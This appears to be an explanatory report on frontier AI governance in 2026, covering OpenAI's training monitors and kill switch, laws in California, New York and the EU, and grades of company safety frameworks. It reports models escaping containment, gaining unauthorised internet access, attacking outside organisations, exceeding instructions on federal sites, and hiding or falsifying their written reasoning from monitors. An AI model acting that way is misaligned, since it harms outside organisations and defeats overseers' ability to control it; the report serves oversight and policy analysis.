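OpenAI also described a broader monitoring system. Before July, it had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such reinforcement learning and testing with models at least as capable as its Sol model. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems to investigate.

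The stages matter because real emergencies are rare. Suppose 100,000 sessions include five dangerous ones. A detector that catches all five but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce about 1,000 false alarms. If the investigators clear 99% of those false alarms, staff will have about 15 alerts to examine, five of them real.

When the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule rightly makes pausing the default when the teams are unsure.

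Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output (their inference compute). If those models need 10,000 chips, the monitors need about 2,000 more. The figure varies across kinds of training and testing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This is a substantial expense, but a leading company could have afforded it earlier.

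### The second pause

The new system faced a real incident on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access during training. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began to check it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job more than two hours after that check began.

That is far longer than the 30 minutes OpenAI had described in August for its most serious alerts. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. The authority to stop a job achieves little if the mechanism for stopping it doesn't work.

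OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated the cause and added two independent layers of protection. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company also disclosed other incidents from the summer, in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in the additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again in future.

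On 18 November it described its revised practice in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models now pass through three stages, with a safety review before each move:

- During research, models work without a live internet connection, and OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring. It does not think that training a model to behave well is enough to prevent harm at this stage.
- During internal deployment, employees use the model for real work. The model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI depends more on the model's own good behaviour, along with filters and monitoring.
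- After public release, the company also investigates suspicious users, and can compare activity across several accounts.

日本時事新聞 explains that a central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in a program. If Control Room breaks down, model output in frontier research stops too. This design is sensible because a fault causes a delay instead of leaving a model running without a working switch.

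The 35 seconds cover only the last step, stopping the job. If monitors took 15 minutes to notice a problem and staff took 30 minutes to decide, the job would keep running for about 46 minutes, and Control Room would account for just over 1% of that. OpenAI has therefore also automated some decisions. If its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the job stops without waiting for a person.

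### What the framework had foreseen

The 2025 framework warned that a model which could act alone for long periods and get around restrictions might undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. This kind of danger appeared in 2026, but the framework did not contain the practical arrangements OpenAI needed to deal with it.

| Need in 2026 | In the 2025 framework | What OpenAI added in 2026 |
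|---|---|---|
| A warning level for hacking ability | Two thresholds, with room for dispute over wording | Provisional treatment of Astra as possibly Critical |
| Safeguards for a Critical model | A promise to specify them later | Stricter isolation and network controls |
| Monitoring during training | One possible safeguard among several | Compulsory monitoring of advanced models that use tools |
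| A decision to stop | A halt at Critical, with leaders making the decision | Individual vetoes and automatic pauses |
| A way to stop quickly | No stated time limit | Control Room and its 35-second limit |
| A rule for restarting | A Critical standard, not yet specified | Reviews of separate kinds of work |

The promise to halt was also weakly worded. OpenAI had to stop only until it had "specified" the necessary standards, so on a literal reading it could restart after writing them down, before anyone had shown that they worked. Elsewhere in the framework, the company promised that safeguards would sufficiently reduce the risk during development. A better clause would have made restarting depend on evidence that the standards worked.

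OpenAI had also prepared its products more thoroughly than its laboratories. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company says, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the July incident. If so, it already had a working defence but was not using it where it was needed.

Nolan recounts that in February critics pointed to a related gap, accusing OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against misalignment when its GPT-5.3-Codex model reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown that ability. That may have been a fair reading of the framework, but it meant waiting for evidence of a second ability before building safeguards that would take time to put in place.

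### Whether the plan worked

The favourable reading, as Goryachev argues, is that OpenAI set a threshold in advance and respected it when the result came back. The August finding supports this, because it led the company to restrict work on a model that had not caused the July incident. OpenAI also accepted expensive delays, though no law required it to halt.

Its response also differed from Anthropic's. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic had argued a few days earlier that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. It based this argument on a 186-page risk report. Such an argument can be an adequate substitute for a pause, but only if someone competent and independent has tried to refute it.

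On an unfavourable reading, the safeguards came after the incident they should have prevented. OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it was still planning the update on 18 August, 11 days after it announced that Astra might have reached that level. The two-week pause is also poor evidence that the threshold worked. OpenAI later said it had paused training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its systems, so it might have stopped even without a framework.

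Both readings are partly right. The framework gave OpenAI a reason to slow down when it found a dangerous ability, and it gave outsiders a standard to hold the company to, but it did much less to ensure that safeguards were ready.

OpenAI had about 15 months between publishing the framework and the July incident. After the incident, it strengthened much of its research environment within weeks, though some work remained on hold for longer. This suggests that at least some of the safeguards could have been built well before the incident. OpenAI could not have known in April 2025 exactly how its models would behave, and tools for monitoring their reasoning might have needed later research. But it didn't need that knowledge to separate research computers from the internet or build a reliable way to stop a job.

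The September incident showed that the repairs made over the summer were incomplete. It also showed that monitoring was useful, since OpenAI noticed the problem within minutes, whereas in July, by Johnson's account, the models had operated over a weekend. Earlier planning would probably have reduced the danger without removing it.

### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

Better procedures had not reassured everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of November. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

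Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. The sources were anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many employees share these views. But some of the sources know about tests that outsiders can't see, and their doubts are about the evidence a safety case would need.

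Researchers told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it. A monitor that reads only what a model writes could miss the problem. OpenAI's detectors also inspect the model's internal activity, which may help, but the company would need to show that they still work when the written reasoning is false.

OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model so that it could improve security.

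Staff at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would protect the public from direct misuse of the models, but it would not have prevented the July incident, which began in an internal test. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Restricting models to internal use could also reduce outside scrutiny. OpenAI publishes safety results and brings in independent testers when it prepares its most capable models for release, so a model that is never released might miss both checks unless outsiders get access earlier.

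## Legal duties and outside enforcement

Everyone who could veto an OpenAI training run in the autumn of 2026 worked for OpenAI. The company also wrote the rules they applied and could change them. This arrangement can work when caution requires little sacrifice, but it is harder to rely on when a competitor is about to release a better model.

A hypothetical developer with yearly sales of $20 billion has promised not to release a model until its safeguards pass a test. The safeguards fail, repairs will take three months, and releasing the model on time anyway would bring in an extra $400 million. If no outsider can punish the developer for breaking its promise, only its conscience and concern for its reputation discourage the release. California's AI law allows a fine of at most $1 million per violation, which would hardly matter. The European Union's maximum fine of 3% of yearly sales would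 be $600 million, but this would cancel the expected profit only if the chance of having to pay were above two in three. A regulator with the power to block the release could remove the profit without a fine.

The developer can also take the easier option of changing the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026, citing its competitors. The policy paper *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* adds that standards differ between companies and that nobody verifies or enforces them.

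### Four degrees of outside force

Outsiders can put pressure on a developer's plan in four ways, which differ in how much choice they leave the developer.

| Degree of force | What the developer has to do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standard | Nothing, though it may choose to follow the standard | The US NIST framework, the Paris Call |
| Duty to publish | Disclose its plan and report on it truthfully | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act |
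| Duty to meet a standard | Reach a level of safety that somebody else has set or can reject | The EU's AI Act and its code of practice |
| Power to stop a model | Withhold or withdraw a model when a government orders it | The European Commission's powers, US export controls |

A law can combine several of these, and a government can have the power to stop a model without having set any standard for it.

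### What the main rules ask a plan to contain

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that covers all kinds of AI. Chen (2026), in *NIST AI RMF Targets Frontier Risk After Slowdown Call*, recommends its four functions to frontier developers. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible for risk. "Map" means working out where a system will operate and what could go wrong there, "Measure" means testing and tracking those risks, and "Manage" means deciding which to deal with first and then dealing with them. These functions correspond closely to the four parts of risk management that Campos and colleagues describe. But NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, so a reckless company could carry out all four functions and still accept a terrible risk.

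California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards they use, and how they protect their models' weights, respond to incidents, and handle the risks of using their models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

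Under California's SB 53, the state can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, so the law does more than force disclosure. But it doesn't say how safe a model has to be, and a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so a rewrite like Anthropic's is legal. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

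New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish a similar framework but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that legislators first passed would also have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban, which weakened the act from a duty to meet a standard to a duty to publish.

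The EU's AI Act sets a loose standard, requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Developers can sign a code of practice to show compliance, and its safety and security chapter asks for more than California law does. Signatories must examine the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of control. They must define measurable levels of each risk, justify which levels are acceptable, leave a safety margin, and send the EU's AI Office a report by the time they release a model. Usually they must also bring in outside evaluators.

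The developer still proposes how much risk is acceptable, but the AI Office can reject the developer's reasoning. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict or recall them, and impose fines.

### How OpenAI fits its practice to the law

OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, less than two months before its models hacked Hugging Face. The document serves both as the framework that California requires and as the public summary that the EU code calls for. OpenAI's main operating company is responsible for it in California, and an Irish subsidiary with its own board is responsible for it in the EU.

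| Subject | What OpenAI has written | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Three tiers of ability for cyberattacks, for weapons and for loss of control | The approach to manipulation is exploratory, as are most of the tiers for loss of control |
| Acceptable risk | OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high | No probability or other numerical limit |
| Unclear tests | OpenAI has treated a model as over a threshold when it couldn't rule this out | No promise to do so every time |
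| Outside experts | OpenAI "may" ask independent evaluators for help | No commitment to ask them |
| Reports | Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its report on its most capable models | It can skip the update if a more capable model is due within a month |
| Changes | OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days | OpenAI decides what to change |

OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Its promise to halt development of a Critical model appears only in that older document. In the new one, OpenAI promises only to withhold a model from deployment. So California could probably fine OpenAI for deploying a model the company had judged too risky, but not for continuing to develop it.

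Unlike the older framework, the new one also depends on the computing-power thresholds set in law. The EU presumes that a model poses a serious risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶, so the EU's rules cover many more models.

It is harder to determine which activities the framework covers. It covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers models in internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and such a test may not count as use at all.

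### Europe's research exemption

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the EU's AI Office documents about how their models had escaped from tests and hacked outside organisations over the summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring how people use models. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a formal request.

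Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the inquiry. In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

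The AI Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this puts pre-release testing beyond the Commission's reach. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The lawyers' reading is more natural, since the exemption was designed to keep regulators out of laboratories. But the exemption is harder to justify here because the experiments harmed organisations that had never agreed to take part.

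If the lawyers are right, the Commission can take a finished model off the market but can't make a developer contain an unfinished one. A company could then reduce its legal exposure by keeping its most dangerous models in-house, as some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were already discussing. Legislators could close this gap without regulating all research by exempting an experiment only while it stays inside the developer's own systems.

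### Power without published criteria in the United States

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. It set up a classified government assessment of models' hacking abilities and a process for choosing "trusted partners" to get early access to new models (Federation of American Scientists, *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*). Developers take part voluntarily. In August the White House announced the resulting framework but chose not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #79*). Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, would see the details (AI Now Institute, *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

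Yet Lawfare reported in October that the Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria".

The United States therefore had the power to stop a model but had no public standard for when to do so. A company outside the programme can't prepare for a test it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or for some other reason. Officials have a reason to keep the exact tests secret, since developers could train their models to pass them. But officials could still publish which dangers count, how severe a danger has to be to stop a model, and who decides.

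Members of Congress proposed putting these powers into law. A June House draft would license independent auditors and allow fines of up to $1 million a day, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Three months of maximum fines would cost the invented developer about $90 million, less than a quarter of the extra sales. The auditors would also judge whether a company's framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which would give the company a duty to meet a standard. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill drafted in July, defines a similar level of protection.

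In September, senators discussed a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's October proposal calls for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic circulated its own bill, which would apply only to risks of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*).

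### A common scale of hazards

Most of these proposals don't specify how dangerous a model has to be before it needs a particular safeguard. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal with no named sponsor, would have the government decide. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. This approach is based on how American agencies already classify nuclear facilities and biological laboratories.

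Federal examiners would then work inside the leading AI companies, with full access to models and facilities. They would check the safeguards while the models were still in development, a stage that Europe's rules may not cover because they exempt research. A common scale would also let outsiders compare companies, which they can't easily do while each company defines its own levels.

The proposal is weaker on enforcement. It doesn't explicitly let an examiner who finds a missing safeguard halt the work. Its penalties for companies that conceal serious risks or ignore warnings appear in a part about military and intelligence AI, so it is unclear what penalty a company would face for hiding a danger in a consumer product. Six months is also a short time to define levels for loss of control, when OpenAI still calls most of its tiers exploratory.

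### Standards that companies write together

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that would need no new law. OpenAI confirmed in September that the three were working on it, and the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

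The companies modelled the new body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokers. But FINRA works because the law requires most brokerage firms to join and a government agency oversees it. A broker that FINRA expels loses much of its business. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but gave up on it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. Nobody has yet said how the new body would enforce its rules. If members can leave, the rules will be voluntary, though still useful if they get competitors to report incidents in the same way.

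Governments have also relied on promises. In November 2026, The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, which had both joined the Seoul commitments in 2024. An alert from one company could help others close the same security gap, but the Paris Call doesn't prevent a signatory from deciding that outside testing isn't appropriate.

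### Objections to binding rules

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of state laws is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and should be replaced by one federal law. The state laws differ less than this suggests. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* describes the approaches of California, New York and Illinois as harmonised, and OpenAI covered California's and the EU's requirements in a single document. California also applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A single federal standard would still make compliance cheaper, which would be worthwhile if the standard was not much weaker than the laws it replaced. In September, dozens of organisations asked the Senate for a federal minimum that states could add to, in a letter published by Americans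 for Responsible Innovation (2026).

Another worry is that the biggest companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Hassabis expects most of the new body's money to come from the industry, which adds to the suspicion. A regulator can still work with industry money. American nuclear operators pay most of their regulator's budget through compulsory fees, and the regulator is safer from pressure because they can't withhold the fees when they dislike a decision.

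AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, proposes similar protections for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators' organisations, give them other significant business, or make any payment depend on what they find. The evaluators should also control what they publish. These conditions would help, but they don't address Gomez's complaint about who writes the standard. To address it, a public agency has to make the final decision on the standard after hearing from smaller companies and people outside the industry.

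Governments may not have the expertise to enforce these duties. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's proposals for federal rules and found that the most important requirements relied on test methods and certified assessors "that do not yet exist". Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that governments can build on the industry's existing practices while keeping authority over the requirements. That is reasonable, but regulators would depend on the companies at first, so they would soon need their own testers.

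The shortage of assessors is a good reason to introduce the duties in stages. A government can require incident reports immediately, because a company needs no outside assessor to write one. It can require an audit before release once enough competent assessors exist. If it does this too early, companies will wait for audits or buy worthless certificates.

Rules also go out of date, as the 10²⁶ figure shows. The EU's approach fits Bengio's advice to keep laws general and let regulators adapt, because the EU puts its detailed expectations in a code, which is easier to revise than the AI Act. But officials could also loosen the rules without a vote. Requiring them to publish their reasons, as California requires of companies, would at least make any loosening visible.

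### Government response to an AI emergency

Some emergency arrangements already exist. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people face imminent death or serious injury. Under the EU code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Government teams that respond to cyberattacks can treat an attack by an AI agent much like any other. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that on 30 September a US Senate subcommittee on disaster management heard experts discuss how to strengthen government computers against such attacks.

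The reporting deadlines are better suited to investigating an incident than to stopping one. In OpenAI's September incident, a model with unauthorised internet access kept running for more than two hours. A report filed at even a 24-hour deadline would have arrived long after the company had stopped the model. Governments also depend on the developer to recognise an incident and decide that the law requires a report.

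Few governments have clear legal authority to act during those hours. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House in July, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). In its November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists a power to stop, compulsory incident reporting and a legal right of access to models among the gaps in British law.

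An earlier proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), is modeled on how the United States handles incidents in other security-critical sectors. Developers would prepare a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system and notify a government agency of any incident, and the agency would then help change the developers' safety procedures. Governments would learn a good deal from this between emergencies. It would help less during an emergency, for which a government also needs an official on duty with the authority to order a shutdown, direct contacts at every frontier developer, and regular drills.

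A developer can't switch off a stolen model that is running on somebody else's computers. Officials would have to find those computers and get the hosting company to cut them off. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require hosting services, as well as developers, to secure the systems they control. That would help with a model in a commercial data centre. With an open-weight model, no shutdown order will reach every copy, and the government can only protect and repair the systems under attack.

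## How risk-management frameworks are graded, and what the grades show

California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, and the EU's AI Office can reject a developer's reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. To use these powers well, officials have to tell good frameworks from bad ones and find out whether companies follow them. Several groups have tried to grade frameworks, and their results give some idea of how well this can be done.

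### Good, followed and effective

A hospital's hand-washing policy can fail because it never says when staff have to wash. It can also be clear but ignored on busy nights. Or staff may follow it while patients keep falling ill, because the germs are in the water supply. An inspector can check the wording by reading the policy, but has to watch the wards to learn whether staff comply, and count infections to learn whether the policy works.

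An AI safety framework can be judged on whether the document is good, whether the company follows it, and whether it reduces harm. Most published grades concern the document, since anyone can read it. Some indices also give credit for conduct, such as publishing test results. Reviewers usually need internal records to find out whether a company follows its framework. The nonprofit METR obtained such records at Anthropic in 2026. There is hardly any evidence on whether frameworks reduce harm.

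### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published unusually detailed grades for twelve companies' frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria taken from the risk-management scheme of Campos and colleagues. Each of the scheme's four parts counts for a quarter of the total.

On each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A bare mention earned 10%, while a structured approach with important gaps earned 50%. A framework scored lower for saying "we may consider" than for saying "we will". One researcher marked the first three parts, another marked governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

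| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
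| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The best framework earned about a third of the marks, and the median score was 18%. No company scored more than 10% for looking for kinds of danger that nobody had listed. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and none stated what probability of severe harm it would accept. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as stopping at least 99% of attacks.

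Companies also scored low on assurance processes, the methods meant to show that a very capable model won't cause harm. The median was 6%, and most companies described research they hoped to do.

The companies did much better at explaining how they decide whether a model can go ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. But few had appointed anyone to challenge the decision. The median score for having a senior risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

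The median score of 18% excludes six companies that had promised a framework under the Seoul commitments but had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Counting each as zero would lower the median to about 14%.

Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, where they did the study, had helped G42 write its framework. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. People at SaferAI also wrote most of the scheme behind the criteria, so SaferAI's help could have given G42 an advantage even if the scoring was fair. The ranking doesn't prove favouritism, and readers can check the published reasons for every score.

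The study's highest grade is also out of date. Anthropic earned 34% for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced with a very different one in February 2026.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a company scores 60% for identifying risks, 60% for analysing them, 60% for its safeguards and nothing for governance. Its average is 45%, the same as that of a company that scores 45% on every part. But nobody at the first company has the authority to stop a dangerous project, so its good work on the other parts may achieve very little.

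An evaluator could deal with this by requiring a minimum score on each part. With a minimum of 30%, the first company would fail and the second would pass. Multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root would also separate them, because the first company's result would be zero and the second's would still be 45%.

xAI and NVIDIA both score 16% overall, but xAI scores only 5% for its safeguards, while NVIDIA scores at least 11% on every part of the assessment.

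The ranking also depends on how much each part counts. If governance were left out, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, 33% to 29%, Meta and Google DeepMind would tie at 23%, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. No set of weights is obviously correct, so small differences between companies mean little. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising a company's scores on three of them from 25% to 50% would add more than one percentage point to its total, about the gap between the two leaders in the full ranking.

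### Whether graders agree

Graders agree more about which companies lead than about the rest. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead. They explain that they graded only the frameworks, whereas AI Lab Watch covered a wider range of safety practices. They also say that Meta's framework contains firmer commitments about modelling risks and monitoring released models. Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

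The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is also broader. Krishan (2026) reports in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* that seven independent experts graded nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition. That edition was still the latest on the institute's website in early December. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, but the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran. A company can have one of the better safety frameworks and still attract serious objections to how customers use its models.

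Anthropic came first, but the index found that the industry as a whole was failing to combat "existential" threats, according to AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). First place therefore didn't mean that the experts thought the company was safe. The institute also campaigns on AI, so readers may want to read the panel's reasons as well as its grades.

An earlier paper, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), proposed a different set of seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Two concern effectiveness, namely whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it and whether it would still work if some of its assumptions were wrong. Three concern adherence, including whether the company could realistically do what it promises and whether staff have the power and resources to do it. The remaining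 two cover transparency and outside scrutiny.

This rubric comes closer to measuring whether a plan would work, but its criteria require more judgement. Two experts could easily disagree about whether a framework is credible, but they should usually agree on whether it names a risk officer. Letter grades at least make the imprecision obvious. Alaga and colleagues suggested applying the rubric through surveys, audits or repeated rounds of discussion among experts, but did not grade any companies.

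Stelling and colleagues expect that frameworks that score well on their 65 criteria would also score well on broader rubrics like this one. That is plausible, but their method gives a company credit for having a threshold even if it is too high to identify a dangerous model. Someone applying the older rubric could give the same framework a failing grade.

### Nuclear and aviation standards as a yardstick

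AI companies can reasonably object to being graded against the standards of nuclear power and aviation, which had decades to develop their methods. A company can't get full marks if they require a method that doesn't exist, such as a reliable way to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, and call their benchmark aspirational. They defend it by arguing that aviation could learn gradually from accidents, while some AI accidents might be irreversible. Regulators and investors may also expect AI companies to provide the same kind of assurance as other dangerous industries.

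The "peer ceiling" estimates what is achievable now. It is the score an imaginary company would get if it copied the best provision from any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median. Companies can't blame immature science for all of the gap between the median and the ceiling, because each of the copied provisions is already in a competitor's framework.

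| Part of risk management | Median | Best provisions combined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 22 points |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 points |

The older industries are therefore a fairer standard for governance than for risk analysis, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without any scientific breakthrough. In risk analysis, even the best provisions combined score only 39%, so a low score may partly reflect what nobody can yet do.

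The peer ceiling is a good measure of how much companies could improve by copying each other. But it would be low if every company had written a poor framework, so it doesn't measure how much risk management the danger requires.

### Whether companies do what they wrote

A framework can earn a high grade for promises the company doesn't keep. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. An earlier draft of the framework contained specific thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. xAI removed the thresholds from the final version, which it published a month after releasing Grok 4.

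Grades can also be too low, because a company may have strict internal rules and say little about them, perhaps on its lawyers' advice. California's law can also discourage the precise promises that graders reward. A company that promises to keep successful attacks below 1% can be fined for missing the target, but it is hard to show that a company broke its word if it said only that it "may consider" improvements.

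An outsider without access to a company can't tell whether its practices are better or worse than its published documents suggest. METR's work at Anthropic is useful because it shows how much access can reveal, and how much of what is revealed the public may still not see.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, one of the hardest parts of the company's policy. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes AI doubling the rate at which the company's models improve, or expects this to happen.

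In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this danger. The report cited a survey of how Anthropic's staff used its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately. The report also did not account for the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

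*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, with the private version that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

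METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. Nobody could measure the acceleration precisely enough to distinguish that from 2. The public wording may have been literally correct, but it made the result sound much more settled than Anthropic thought it was.

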